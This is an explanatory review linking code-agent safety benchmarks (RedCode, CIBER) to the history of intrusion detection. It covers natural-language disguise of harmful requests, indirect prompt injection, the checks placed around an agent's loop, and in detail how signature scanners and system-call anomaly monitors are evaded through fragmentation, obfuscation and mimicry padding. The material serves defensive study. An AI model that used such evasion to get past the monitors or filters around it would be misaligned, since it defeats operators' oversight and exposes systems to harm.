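# Misuse detection, anomaly detection and disguised instructions to code interpreter agents

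## Intrusion detection and code interpreter agents: the background

A code interpreter agent is a language model that writes code, runs it on a real system, reads the result and continues. The model has usually learned to decline requests it takes to be harmful, but how often it declines depends on the form of the request. For example, a user who wants to delete the file that lists a Linux machine's user accounts can give the agent a few lines of Python to run, or ask in one English sentence for a script that deletes the file. Either request has the same effect if the agent carries it out. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *RedCode*, a benchmark of risky operations for code agents, that agents reject unsafe operations less often when they are described in words than when they are given as code. Ba, Li and Li (2026) repeated the comparison on six models in *CIBER*. On average, the harmful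 effect occurred in 48.4% of cases for code and 62.5% for step-by-step descriptions, though the pattern did not hold for every model. They call this "natural language disguise" and attribute it to defences that match patterns without understanding what a request would do.

Both benchmarks use three forms of request. A code snippet is the code itself. A text summary states in one sentence what the code should do; Ba and colleagues call this form "natural language". A code description explains the program step by step in words, such as import this module, use it to collect the file paths, store them in a variable, and print each one. Ba and colleagues took their 25 risk scenarios from RedCode, so CIBER adds new models and attack methods but no new harmful operations.

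The criticism that a detector merely matches patterns is an old one in computer security. Researchers in intrusion detection, the field that deals with detecting attacks on a computer from the traces they leave, have long studied pattern-matching detectors, how attackers evade them, and the alternatives.

### Known attacks and unusual behaviour

Misuse detection compares monitored activity, such as a network packet, a command or one run of a program, with a list of known attacks and flags any match. Each entry in the list is a signature, a pattern that stands for an attack, such as a byte string, a function name or a command. Many people therefore call the approach signature-based detection. In *A Software Architecture to support Misuse Intrusion Detection*, Kumar and Spafford (1995) wrote that misuse detection is traditionally understood to target "specific, precisely representable techniques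 of computer system abuse". They argued that pattern matching suits this target well because each technique can become one pattern and a program can check many patterns at once against the operating system's logs.

Anomaly detection starts from the other end. It needs a profile $P$ of normal behaviour, usually learned from past activity, and it flags $x$ if $x$ lies too far from the profile:

$$d(x, P) > t$$

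Here $d$ is a distance measure and $t$ is a threshold that the operator sets. *Open-World Network Intrusion Detection*, a chapter on machine learning in security, describes the profile for network traffic as a benign baseline established in advance.

Misuse detection and anomaly detection treat new kinds of activity differently. Misuse detection treats anything that matches no signature as harmless, so it depends on attacks being repeated, and a new attack passes until someone writes a signature for it. Anomaly detection flags anything far from the profile of normal activity. It can therefore catch an attack nobody has described, but it can also raise an alarm over a software update or an employee working late. Because it depends on attacks looking unusual and legitimate work looking usual, an attacker can evade it by making an attack look ordinary.

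The idea of a profile goes back to James P. Anderson Co.'s *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980). The customer for this report already kept audit trails, records of computer use that came largely from its accounting programs. Anderson assumed that a security officer could use these records to work out "normal" ranges: the hours at which a person usually runs a job, how long the job takes, and which programs and files it touches. The report ranked insiders by how hard they would be to catch. A masquerader, who works under somebody else's identity, adds extra use to the account and so should show up through odd hours or an abnormal volume of data. A legitimate user who abuses real permissions is harder to catch, because the records may contain no abnormal pattern. Anderson thought that no statistical method could feasibly detect such a user pulling two extra records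 from a database. The clandestine user is the hardest to catch, because they take control of the machine and operate below the level at which it keeps records.

Anderson also pointed out that a profile is only as precise as the user's habits are regular, so if someone works at any hour of any day, no hour can be treated as abnormal for that user.

Dorothy Denning's model, as published in 1987, turned this idea into a general design that did not depend on any particular machine or type of intrusion. A system that follows it keeps a historical profile for each user, compares each new audit record with the appropriate profile, updates the profile when necessary and reports any anomaly. Many later misuse and anomaly detectors built on Denning's model.

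In specification-based detection, someone writes rules for what a program is allowed to do, and the detector flags activity that breaks them. This method uses neither a list of attacks nor a learned profile. *Specification-based Detection for Unix Privileged Programs* (Ko, 1995) gives such rules for programs that run with special privileges, so that a monitor can report an intrusion even if no one knew beforehand which flaw it exploited.

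### The agent's loop and five places for a check

An agent works in a loop that Ba and colleagues call "Think-Code-Execute-Observe". The model writes code to meet a request, the system executes the code, and the model reads the output or error message and decides what to do next. Because the agent can correct itself, a harmful program that crashes on the first attempt may work on the second. Whatever the agent reads along the way also becomes new input, so an attacker can plant instructions in a web page or a file and wait for the agent to open it. Security researchers call planting instructions in an agent's input "prompt injection", and they call it "indirect" when the instructions arrive in data the agent reads rather than in the user's message.

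A defender can place checks at five points around the loop: the incoming text, the model's own refusal, the generated code, the running process and the record of actions.

Checks on incoming text run before the model acts. Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, reviewed widely used open-source detectors of prompt injection and found that they combine three methods. Some detectors search for hand-written word patterns. Some use a classifier, a smaller model that has learned from labelled attacks to tell malicious text from harmless text. Others measure how similar the text is to stored malicious prompts. Word patterns and similarity lookups are forms of misuse detection, since both compare the text with known attacks. Word patterns miss paraphrases and attacks in languages other than English, while similarity lookups miss attacks whose meaning is unlike anything in the store. A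 classifier has no explicit list of attacks, but it learns what they look like from examples, so it is nearer to misuse detection than to a profile of normal behaviour. It copes better with paraphrase, though Munirathinam cites studies in which attackers who adapted to such defences got past them more than half the time. Defenders also run classifiers over retrieved documents and the output of tools. *AgentSys* (2026) describes guardrails that remove flagged passages before the text reaches the model, and notes that they sometimes remove harmless passages too.

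Trained refusal has no close counterpart in classical intrusion detection, because the component that judges the request is also the one that would carry it out. Developers trained the model to decline harmful requests without giving it a list of forbidden operations, so experiments are needed to find out what it learned to react to. It may have learned something much like signatures, such as the names of sensitive files or dangerous functions, or it may work out what an operation would do and refuse on that basis. Some agents have no other protection. OpenInterpreter, one of the two agent programs in CIBER, gives the model direct access to the terminal with no safety filter.

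The usual check on generated code is a syntax filter, a program that parses code before it runs and blocks listed functions, imports or commands. OpenCodeInterpreter, the other agent program in CIBER, has one. Of the five checks, this is the clearest case of misuse detection, because it consists of a list and a matching procedure. However, its position in the loop complicates the puzzle, because by the time the filter runs, even a request made in words has become code. The form of the request can therefore affect the filter's result only through the code the model writes.

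A defender can check the running process in more than one way. OpenCodeInterpreter executes code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. A sandbox resembles specification-based detection because someone has decided beforehand what the process may do, but it prevents a forbidden act, whereas a detector would report it. A defender could instead use anomaly detection at the same point in the loop, recording the requests that a program normally makes to the operating system and raising an alarm when a run departs from them.

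The record of an agent's actions is similar to Anderson's audit trail, and designers have used it in much the same way. *TraceAegis* (2025) applies anomaly detection to the history of an agent's behaviour and provides a benchmark of thousands of normal and abnormal behaviours from healthcare and corporate procurement. Checking the record is an appealing way to detect disguised instructions because it depends on what the agent did, however the instructions were worded. But if the record is checked only after the agent has acted, the damage may already be done.

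### Errors, refusals and successes

Any detector can make two kinds of error. NIST (2003), the US standards agency, defines a false positive, or false alarm, as an alert that normal activity causes, and it measures the rate in a given environment over a particular period. The same detector can therefore have different false positive rates in a university and a bank. InformIT's *Intrusion Detection Overview* describes the opposite error, a false negative, as a network detector's failure to detect malicious traffic.

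Benchmarks for agents mostly report other quantities. If $N$ is the number of test cases, $S$ the number in which the harmful effect occurred and $R$ the number that the benchmark scored as refused or blocked, then

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{S}{N}, \qquad \text{rejection rate} = \frac{R}{N}.$$

The rejection rate and the attack success rate need not add up to 100%, because Guo and colleagues separate both from a third outcome, execution failure, in which the agent goes along with the request but never achieves the harmful effect. Across CIBER's tests with text summaries, the average attack success rate was 56.3% and the average rejection rate was 11.3%, which leaves about a third of the cases as execution failures. A weak model can therefore look safe on the attack success rate because its code does not work. An execution failure is still a false negative for the checks around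 the loop, since they let the attack through and it failed for another reason.

Ba and colleagues decide whether an attack succeeded by inspecting the system afterwards, for instance by comparing files with backups or checking the running processes, because an agent can apologise, decline in words and run the code anyway. They define safe rejection more loosely, as any case where the agent's response showed no compliance and the system did not change. Under their definition, failing to retrieve the information the attacker wanted counts as no change. The category also does not distinguish between a model that declined and a syntax filter that blocked the code. A drop in the rejection rate is therefore evidence that some defence has weakened, but it does not show which one.

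Both benchmarks also provide little information about false positives, because their test cases are risky by design. An agent that refused every request, even harmless ones, would earn a perfect score.

### Three claims to test

The statement that agents fall for disguised instructions because their defences match patterns combines at least two claims, and the usual remedy adds another. Each could be true while the others are false.

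1. Agents' defences work like signatures. If so, refusals should follow the surface of a request, such as a telling file name or function name, and should fall away when the surface changes and the operation stays the same. Harmless code with an alarming surface should also draw refusals. For a syntax filter the claim is true by construction. For trained refusal it is a conjecture about what the model has learned.

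2. Disguised instructions beat these defences in the way that evasions beat signatures, by removing the feature that the check looks for while keeping the effect. Guo and colleagues suggest a different explanation: text is "inherently less risky" as an input because it needs further interpretation before anything can run, and agents then fail to recognise the danger underneath. On that account a model may take a description lightly because it is still a step away from execution, with no missing pattern involved. Both explanations predict that agents will refuse words less often than code, so the headline result cannot decide between them.

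3. Anomaly detection would do better. A monitor of behaviour would have to catch the harmful operation in whichever form the request came, without burying its operator in false alarms, and it would have to hold up against attackers who imitate normal activity. It would also need a normal to compare with. An agent that writes a new program for every task may be as hard to profile as Anderson's user with no fixed hours, and one that misuses permissions it really holds may leave as little trace as Anderson's legitimate user with two extra records.

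## How attackers evade signature matching

To evade signature matching, an attacker has to change whatever the detector compares with its signatures while keeping the attack's effect. Researchers showed how to do this with network packets in the 1990s and with program files a few years later. In 2009 one group produced machine code that looks like English prose. Disguised instructions may get past an agent's defences in the same way.

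### Two machines, two versions of one message

A network intrusion detection system usually copies packets as they pass and has to work out from the copies what message the target machine will end up with. Ptacek and Newsham (1998) showed in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* that an attacker can deliberately cause the system to get this message wrong.

Most detectors of the time searched for a substring. If a known attack on web servers always contained the name of a certain script, the detector raised an alarm when that name appeared in the data. This is easy once the detector has the whole string, but the string may travel in pieces. The Internet Protocol (IP), which carries packets between networks, allows machines to break a packet into fragments because some networks can carry only smaller packets. Each fragment has an offset, a number that gives its place in the original packet.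 The receiving machine uses the offsets to reassemble the fragments, whatever order they arrive in.

Fragments can also overlap. If two of them contain different data for the same position, the receiving machine must discard one version, and operating systems differ in which one they keep. Ptacek and Newsham found that Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.6 always kept the data that arrived first. Linux and 4.4BSD, a version of Unix, kept the data that arrived second if its fragment began at an earlier position and extended into the first fragment.

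Suppose that a detector has a single signature, the harmless word "cat", and that someone sends the two fragments below. (Real fragments start at multiples of eight bytes, which the example ignores.)

| Order of arrival | Starts at position | Text |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | `ow sat` |
| Second | 0 | `the cat` |

Counting from zero, positions 5 and 6 now have two candidates, "ow" and "at". A machine that keeps the older data ends up with "the cow sat", while one that keeps the newer data ends up with "the cat sat". If the detector keeps the older data and the target runs Linux, the target receives "cat" but the detector has no "cat" to match, even though its signature and search are correct. If the detector kept the newer data instead, the attacker could swap the two pairs of letters to get "cat" past it to any Windows machine on the same network.

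Overlap is one way the detector and the target can end up with different data. In what Ptacek and Newsham call an insertion attack, the detector accepts a packet that the target rejects, so the detector's copy contains extra data that breaks up the telltale string. In an evasion attack, the target accepts a packet that the detector rejects, so the detector's copy is missing part of the string. Making the detector stricter about what it accepts reduces insertion but makes evasion easier.

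Some of these mismatches are ordinary bugs. For example, a detector may fail to verify a checksum, the number that lets a receiver recognise a damaged packet. Others would remain even in a detector without bugs, because the packets do not carry enough information to determine how the target will process them. The detector would also need details of the target's operating system, the network's layout, and whether the target has run out of memory and started dropping packets.

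Ptacek and Newsham tested four popular products by sending a known web-server attack in different arrangements of packets to a machine that showed what a real target would receive. All four products detected the attack when it arrived whole and when it arrived one character at a time in ordered segments of TCP, the protocol that runs on top of IP and carries continuous streams of data. But none detected it in any of the IP fragmentation tests that the researchers could run, even when the fragments arrived in order and did not overlap.

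This is strong evidence that the products of 1998 were poor, but weak evidence about overlapping fragments, since a detector that cannot handle orderly fragments fails whether or not they overlap. The argument that overlap is a hard problem depends on differences in how operating systems handle it.

One remedy is to remove the ambiguity before the traffic reaches the detector or the target. Handley, Paxson and Kreibich, in *Network Intrusion Detection*, proposed a traffic normalizer, a device that sits in the path of incoming traffic and repairs the packet stream so that both should reconstruct the same message. Ptacek and Newsham also pointed out that overlapping fragments are rare in ordinary traffic, so a detector could raise an alarm over the overlap itself. With this simple form of anomaly detection, the operator would learn that someone was probably attacking, but not what the attack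 was. The problem lasted well beyond the products of 1998. Cheng, Lin and colleagues (2012), in *Evasion Techniques*, still counted packet splitting and duplicate insertion among five common techniques to try against the systems of their day.

### Code that changes its form and keeps its function

A virus scanner can read the whole file, so it does not have to infer how the pieces fit together. But an attacker can choose among many different programs that do the same thing.

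Classic virus scanners look for a sequence of bytes taken from the virus. In *Static Analysis of Executables to Detect Malicious Patterns*, Christodorescu and Jha (2003) used two simple changes to disguise four viruses that three commercial scanners (Norton, McAfee and Command) all recognised. They inserted instructions that do nothing, and they shuffled the instructions in the file while adding jumps so that the processor would still execute them in the original order. All three scanners missed all four disguised viruses. The do-nothing instructions alone were enough to hide Chernobyl, a virus whose spread had peaked five years earlier, from Norton.

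A scanner can allow for do-nothing instructions by matching a pattern with optional gaps instead of a fixed string. But the gaps don't help when an attacker stores a program's intermediate results in different registers (the processor's small storage slots) or replaces an instruction with another that has the same result.

A year later the same two researchers ran a larger test. Christodorescu and Jha (2004), in *Testing Malware Detectors*, define an obfuscation as a transformation $\sigma$ that turns a program $p$ into a program $\sigma(p)$ such that, for every input $I$,

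$$p(I) \subseteq \sigma(p)(I)$$

Here $p(I)$ stands for the outputs the program produces on that input. The new program does everything the old one did and may do more. The researchers applied four such transformations to eight Visual Basic viruses: adding useless code, reordering statements, renaming variables, and encoding part of the program so that it decodes itself when it runs. This produced between 31 and 5,592 variants of each virus, which they submitted to Norton, Sophos and McAfee.

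The researchers also worked out which parts of a virus each scanner was matching. They encoded a section of the virus and submitted the virus to the scanner again. If the scanner still recognised it, the encoded section contained no part of the signature. If not, they divided the section and repeated the test. For a signature of $k$ statements in a program of $n$ statements, the number of queries grows at most in proportion to $k \log n$. An attacker could do the same without knowing how the scanner works internally.

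The table gives their results for four of the viruses. The first figure in each cell is the signature's share of the virus's text, and the second is the share of variants that the scanner missed.

| Scanner | Anna Kournikova | Melissa | Lucky2 | Yovp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norton | 3% / 12% | 100% / 87% | 6% / 85% | 7% / 56% |
| Sophos | 41% / 12% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| McAfee | 100% / 75% | 23% / 5% | 22% / 53% | 20% / 38% |

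When a scanner used the whole virus as its signature, it missed 75% to 100% of the variants. This kind of signature almost never causes a false alarm, because no harmless program contains the entire virus, but a change anywhere in the virus can prevent a match. Shorter signatures generally caught more variants, but not reliably. Norton used a single line as its signature for Lucky2 and still missed 85% of the variants.

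Scanners missed some variants because they handled code differently from the software that would run it. Visual Basic keywords are not case-sensitive, but some scanners treated them as if they were, so changing the case of one letter hid the virus. Reordering the statements defeated scanners about as often as encoding them did, even though a scanner could have recovered the original order by following the jumps. Christodorescu and Jha concluded that the scanners wrongly treated the order of statements in the file as the order in which they run. Renaming variables was much less effective, and McAfee caught almost every variant made that way.

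The scanners could also flag harmless files. When the researchers saved a draft of their paper containing the table of extracted signatures, the antivirus program on one author's computer identified the document as infected and quarantined it because it contained strings that matched the program's signatures.

Scanner makers had plenty of time to respond to these results. But in a 2015 master's thesis, *An analysis of malware evasion techniques against modern AV engines*, Haffejee found that an attacker could still evade several antivirus engines.

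### Matching behaviour instead of bytes

According to *A Semantics-Based Approach to Malware Detection* (2008), obfuscation defeats signature matching because the matching checks a program's syntax, not what the program does. One response is to compare something closer to the program's function.

Christodorescu and Jha built a prototype of this kind, called SAFE, in 2003. It first builds a control flow graph, a map of which instructions can follow which, so that added jumps no longer hide the order of execution. It then labels instructions that don't affect the result, such as those that do nothing. Finally, it compares the program with a pattern that has placeholders where a signature would name particular registers. For example, a pattern for copying a value from $A$ to $B$ and using $B$ two steps later would match whichever registers the virus used for $A$ and $B$.

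SAFE recognised all ten versions of each of the four viruses, including the originals, and raised no false alarms on four ordinary programs. The test was small, and the researchers made the disguises themselves by varying features such as the number of do-nothing instructions and jumps, which SAFE was built to handle. SAFE was also slow, taking about 16 minutes to check a media player of roughly one megabyte, not counting the time other software needed to disassemble it.

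In 2005 Christodorescu, Jha and three colleagues took the idea further with a semantics-aware detector, which compares programs with templates of malicious behaviour. A template might describe a loop that reads data from memory, decrypts it and writes the result somewhere else. Different viruses can match the same template if they contain instructions that do this. The detector could recognise malicious code despite several common disguises, including reordered instructions, renamed registers and inserted junk. Later theoretical work showed that it was complete for a number of common obfuscations, meaning that it would miss no variant made using them.

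The detector handled equivalent instructions less well. A program had to contain each operation in the same form as the template, so a template that doubled a number by multiplying it by two would not match a program that doubled it by shifting its binary digits. The program also had to update memory in the same order as the template. An attacker therefore had to work harder than against a byte signature, but could still look for a way to produce the same effect without matching the template.

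### Machine code that looks like English

Another group of defences inspected incoming data for anything that resembled executable code, rather than for particular attacks. They mainly looked for shellcode, the machine code that an attacker inserts into a running program to take control of it.

By 2009 attackers were already encoding shellcode so that its bytes looked different each time, but encoded shellcode needs a decoder that can run as it stands. *English Shellcode* (Mason, Small and colleagues, 2009) showed that even the decoder can be made to resemble English prose. Some researchers had argued that a detector could always find the decoder, because working code would have features that ordinary data lacks.

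A computer stores letters and machine instructions alike as numbers, so the same bytes can be valid as both. Almost any sentence is useless as a program, however, and ordinary English text provides only a limited range of instructions. The researchers automated the search for text that would also work as code. For this they used an n-gram language model, which learns from a large body of English to estimate how probable a word $w_i$ is after the few words before it:

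$$P(w_i \mid w_{i-n+1}, \ldots, w_{i-1})$$

A language model generated plausible English word sequences, and a separate program kept those that also did the required work when the processor ran them. The process usually took less than an hour on ordinary hardware.

The experiment shows that data can resemble text and still be executable, so a detector cannot assume a message is safe just because it is statistically similar to prose. Mason and colleagues say that their output differs from authentic English, and Slashdot's *English Shell Code Could Make Security Harder* compared it to spam. But the researchers were concerned that a detector would struggle to separate the two reliably at the speed of network traffic.

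The disguise was also bulky. In *English Shellcode* (dave, 2009), a post to a security mailing list, a practitioner noted that a disguised program that did nothing except exit took up about two kilobytes. He or she called the technique "a bit overkill" for defeating an intrusion detection system, which attackers had easier ways of doing.

English shellcode differs from the natural-language disguise in CIBER. The words in the shellcode have no useful meaning, and the processor runs their bytes as machine code. A description given to a code interpreter agent works because the model interprets the words and writes a program from them. English shellcode is evidence against judging an input by its appearance, but it provides little evidence about whether a model recognises danger in an English sentence.

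### One effect, many forms

These evasions have a common structure. Let $D(x)$ be the detector's reading of an input $x$, let $T(x)$ be the target's reading, and let $E$ be the effect that follows from the target's reading. A signature $s$ catches the original attack because $s$ appears in $D(x)$. The attacker needs another input $x'$ such that

$$E(T(x')) = E(T(x)) \quad \text{and} \quad s \text{ does not appear in } D(x').$$

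With overlapping fragments, the target can reconstruct the original message while the detector reconstructs a different one. When a virus's instructions are reordered, the scanner reads them from top to bottom, while the processor follows the jumps. English shellcode gets past a detector that reads it as prose, but the processor executes it as instructions. In each case, an attacker can produce the same effect in many forms, and the detector misses the effect they share.

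*Testing Defensive Systems* (Rubin, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2005) treats packet fragmentation and code obfuscation as a single testing problem. The tester starts with a known attack and a set of rules for transforming it, then checks whether a defence detects every version the rules can produce. For networks, one rule in Christodorescu (2004) is that any fragmentation of an attack is also an attack. Because the rules can be applied repeatedly, one attack soon yields a very large number of versions, and signature matching catches only those that still contain the signature.

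Defenders can bring $D$ closer to $T$, as a traffic normalizer does with packets and SAFE does by following jumps. They can also match something closer to $E$, as the 2005 detector did with its templates.

A code interpreter agent's syntax filter examines the text of a program, and the interpreter runs the program. Attackers can evade the filter when the two treat the same text differently. Command blocklists in current coding agents have the same weakness.

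Trained refusal is only partly like signature matching, because the model that accepts or refuses a request also carries it out. To write a program that deletes a file, the model must have registered, at some level, that the request was to delete a file. So if it refuses a request given as a code snippet but accepts the same request described in words, it may have understood both, whereas a scanner that misses a disguised virus has not recognised it.

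### What no program can decide

The ideal detector would ignore a program's form and decide whether it has the same effect as a known attack. In 1987 Fred Cohen, who did much of the early research on computer viruses, showed a limit to this approach by proving that no program can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether it is a virus.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a perfect virus detector existed. Someone could then write a program that runs the detector on its own code, spreads if the detector classifies it as "not a virus", and otherwise stops without spreading. Either classification is wrong, so a perfect detector cannot exist.

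The same argument shows that no program can always decide whether two programs have the same effect. Suppose that a program $Q$ could, and let $H$ be a program that does nothing. Someone could then write a program $P$ that runs $Q$ to check whether $P$ and $H$ are equivalent. $P$ deletes a file if $Q$ returns yes and does nothing, like $H$, if $Q$ returns no, so $Q$ is wrong either way. Christodorescu and Jha met this limit in a practical task, removing the useless code that an attacker has inserted. To do this, a detector has to decide whether a stretch of code is equivalent to an empty program, which no method can do in every case.

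Cohen's result rules out only a detector that always gives an answer and is right about every program. A detector could still be right about most of the programs people actually meet, and Christodorescu and Jha expected that one could find and remove many common kinds of useless code with acceptable overhead. A detector can also avoid missing any attack by blocking every program it is unsure about, but this causes false alarms. Those may be tolerable on a machine that runs a few known programs but unbearable on an agent's machine, which runs new code all day.

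The practical question is also often narrower than Cohen's, because a scanner maker usually has the original virus and wants to recognise altered copies of it. Christodorescu and Jha hoped that this narrower problem would favour the defender. They cited a 2001 proof that no general method can obfuscate every program, and took it to suggest that an attacker with limited computing power could not completely hide a virus's behaviour. But the proof establishes only that some programs cannot be obfuscated, and those may not include viruses.

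A defender can also run the program and observe its behaviour. By 2003, antivirus software did this to detect viruses that encrypt themselves. It ran the suspect program in an isolated environment and scanned the memory repeatedly, because such a virus has to decrypt itself before it can act. Running the program avoids having to predict what it would do on every possible input, but reveals only what it does in the observed runs. A detector must still distinguish harmful behaviour from normal behaviour, which attackers can imitate in a mimicry attack.

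## System-call anomaly detection and mimicry attacks

A program can do little lasting damage without system calls, which are requests to the operating system for actions such as opening a file, sending data over a network or starting another program. An attacker can rewrite a program's code in many ways, but the harmful effect still depends on some of these calls. In the 1990s, researchers therefore began to look for attacks in records of system calls, using anomaly detection instead of signatures.

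### A profile made of short sequences

In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues took inspiration from the immune system, which can react to foreign material it has never encountered. Most earlier anomaly detectors had profiled users, but Forrest and colleagues profiled individual programs that run with full administrative privileges, because these programs can do the most harm and behave more regularly than people do.

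The detector first records the system calls a program makes in normal use, moves a short window along the record and stores every sequence that appears in the window. It then moves the same window along a new record and counts the sequences missing from the store.

Suppose that a small program reads its settings from one file, then opens a second file, reads it and adds a line. Its normal trace is:

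open, read, close, open, read, write, close

A window of three calls produces five sequences, which make up the whole profile:

1. open, read, close
2. read, close, open
3. close, open, read
4. open, read, write
5. read, write, close

Suppose an attacker takes control just after the program closes its settings file, and makes it open the list of user accounts and add a line. The trace becomes open, read, close, open, write, close.

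| Window in the attack trace | In the profile? |
|---|---|
| open, read, close | Yes |
| read, close, open | Yes |
| close, open, write | No |
| open, write, close | No |

Two of the four windows are mismatches, because this program normally reads a file before writing to it.

The 1996 detector used windows of 5, 6 and 11 calls. It stored them in a looser form, listing for each call which calls could follow one place later, two places later and so on. In the researchers' example, with a window of four, changing one call in a trace of eight caused four mismatches out of a possible 18, or 22%.

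Their main test was on sendmail, a program that delivers email. They sent 112 artificial messages, chosen to cover as many normal variations as possible, and recorded more than 1.5 million system calls. With windows of six calls, the profile had only about 1,500 entries, and hardly any new ones appeared after about the first 3,000 calls. They then compared other behaviour with profiles like this one.

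| Behaviour | Mismatches, windows of six |
|---|---|
| Other programs, compared with sendmail's profile | 4.8–32.1% |
| Attack that makes sendmail append a message to a protected file | 4.1% |
| Attack that overflows sendmail's memory through its error log (four runs) | 1.5–4.2% |
| Attack through an old mail alias that unpacks files | 0.3% |
| Attack on the printing program lpr, compared with lpr's profile | 1.4% |
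| Two failed attacks on sendmail | 0.4% and 1.7% |
| Harmless error: two accounts forwarding mail to each other | 1.8% |

All the attacks left traces, but the forwarding loop's mismatch rate was six times that of the alias attack and higher than that of one run of the memory attack. An alarm threshold low enough to catch every attack would also flag the loop. The study did not set a threshold or measure false positives on a working mail server. For *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (1998), Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji later collected normal behaviour from a live user environment as well as from artificial tests.

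Forrest and colleagues expected the method to work for many programs because most programs run unchanging code that makes system calls at fixed places. Code interpreter agents do not meet this condition. The researchers also expected the method to miss some attacks on ordinary programs. For example, an intruder who logs in with a stolen password may never cause a privileged program to do anything unusual.

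### Hiding an attack among normal calls

Evading a profile seems much harder than evading a signature, because the attacker has to stay within a small set of normal patterns rather than avoid a small set of known attack patterns. The researchers estimated that sendmail's profile covered only about 0.00005% of the possible patterns of system calls.

In *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Wagner and Soto (2002) showed how an attacker could evade a system-call anomaly detector. They left out signature-based detectors, which they considered "child's play" to evade. They assumed that the attacker knows how the anomaly detector works and can estimate its profile, for instance by running the same software on a similar machine. They also assumed that the attacker can take control of the program without raising an alarm. This is often realistic, because an attacker can exploit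 a memory error to redirect a program without making any system call. The detector can detect the attack only once the attacker starts using the program to do harm.

Let $\Sigma^*$ be the set of all possible sequences of system calls. Within it, let $\mathcal{A}$ be the sequences that the detector accepts without an alarm, and let $\mathcal{M}$ be the sequences that achieve the attacker's goal. A mimicry attack exists exactly when the two sets overlap:

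$$\mathcal{A} \cap \mathcal{M} \neq \emptyset$$

The attacker can make $\mathcal{M}$ very large by adding calls that have no effect on the attack. For example, a program can read zero bytes from a file or try to open a file that does not exist. The second call fails, but the detectors that Wagner and Soto knew of ignored whether calls succeeded. Wagner and Soto found that an attacker could use nearly every Linux system call as padding, though one exception was the call that ends the program.

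If $N$ is the set of padding calls and the attack needs the calls $M_1, \ldots, M_n$ in that order, then $\mathcal{M}$ includes every sequence of the form

$$N^* M_1 N^* M_2 N^* \cdots N^* M_n N^*$$

where $N^*$ stands for any number of padding calls, including none.

In the toy example, the attacker can insert a read of zero bytes between the open and the write, which makes the trace open, read, close, open, read, write, close. Three windows that are all in the profile, "close, open, read", "open, read, write" and "read, write, close", replace the two unfamiliar ones. A longer window would not help, because the whole trace now matches the normal one call for call. The two traces differ only in details that the detector does not record, such as which file the program opened.

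For a real program, the attacker needs software to find the right padding. With windows of six, whether a call raises an alarm depends only on that call and the five before it. Wagner and Soto could therefore represent the detector as a finite-state machine, which is a set of states with rules for moving between them. Each state was a sequence of five calls. They built a second machine for the attack and its padded variants, combined the two and searched for a path that completed the attack without raising an alarm. The detector's machine typically had a few thousand states, and the search took less than a second.

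They tried this on pH, a descendant of the 1996 detector and the only one they could obtain in working form with source code. pH raises alarms and also slows a suspicious program down, doubling the delay for each mismatched window among the last 128 calls. The researchers trained it on wuftpd, a file-transfer server, by running hundreds of large downloads over two days. They then chose, more or less at random, an existing attack script that gave the attacker a command line with full privileges, and pH detected the script in its original form.

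The script's harmful part made 15 system calls. Nine of these were repetitions that the researchers could merge into one, but the search still found no undetectable version, because no amount of padding could make three of the remaining calls fit the server's profile. The researchers therefore changed the attack to add an account with full privileges to the password file instead of opening a command line. This required eight calls. After a few hours of work with the search program, they had a version that caused no mismatches and was about 135 calls long, almost all of them padding.

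In this experiment, Wagner and Soto produced an undetectable sequence of calls but not a working attack, since they did not build the modified script or run it against a machine protected by pH. They checked the sequence with stide, a stricter relative of pH, and it found no mismatches. They tested only one attack, one server and one detector, and said that this was enough to establish a risk but not to measure it. The profile did limit the attacker, who could not open a command line without causing mismatches and had to create a permanent account with full privileges instead, but such an account is about as useful to an attacker.

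### Blind spots

Tan, Killourhy and Maxion (2002), in *Undermining an Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection System Using Common Exploits*, independently reached a similar result. They identified kinds of unusual behaviour that a detector could not pick up, then modified common attacks to produce only those kinds. Inoue and Somayaji (2006), in *What Happened to Anomaly Detection?*, credit Tan and others with the first implemented mimicry attacks, which grew out of a study of how window size affected the detector's results.

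The toy detector has a blind spot of this sort. Suppose an attacker makes the program open, read and close one file after another. Every window of three calls in the trace is familiar, because the profile contains "open, read, close", "read, close, open" and "close, open, read". But the longer sequence "close, open, read, close" never occurred in normal use, and a window of four would reveal it. More generally, a detector with a window of $w$ calls misses any unfamiliar sequence in which every run of $w$ calls is familiar.

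Lengthening the window removes this blind spot, but a program can produce more distinct sequences in legitimate use as the sequences get longer, so the detector needs more training before it stops raising false alarms. A longer window would still miss the padded attack in the previous example.

### Checking arguments and return addresses

Wagner and Soto advised designers to record more about each system call, including its arguments and whether it failed. Arguments are the details a program passes with a call, such as the name of the file to open. They matter for the requests code agents receive because deleting the list of user accounts can involve the same system call as deleting a temporary file, with a different file name.

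Mutz, Valeur and colleagues, in *Anomalous System Call Detection*, built a detector that learns what arguments are normal for each system call in each application. One of its models considers only the length of a piece of text, such as a file name. During training it estimates the mean length $\mu$ and the variance $\sigma^2$. It then gives a text of length $l$, if this is longer than the mean, the score

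$$p(l) = \frac{\sigma^2}{(l-\mu)^2}$$

This score comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can stray far from its mean, whatever its distribution. Suppose a program's file names average 20 characters, with a variance of 25. A name of 70 characters scores $25/50^2$, or 1%, so it looks suspicious. Another model uses how often different characters occur, and the detector combines the models' scores to classify the call.

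This approach can expose padding, because calls that do nothing often have strange arguments. According to Inoue and Somayaji, an earlier detector by some of the same researchers caught the attack that Wagner and Soto had designed. But Mutz and colleagues acknowledge that their detector will miss an attack that does not affect the arguments or whose arguments are indistinguishable from normal values. It also does not use the order of calls. A short, ordinary-looking file name would pass the length test even if the program should never touch that file, so another model would have to catch it.

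A detector can also check where in the program a system call came from. When one function calls another, the program stores a return address, the place where it should continue afterwards. The stored addresses form a chain that shows how the program reached its current point. System calls made by code that an attacker has inserted into the program should have the wrong chain.

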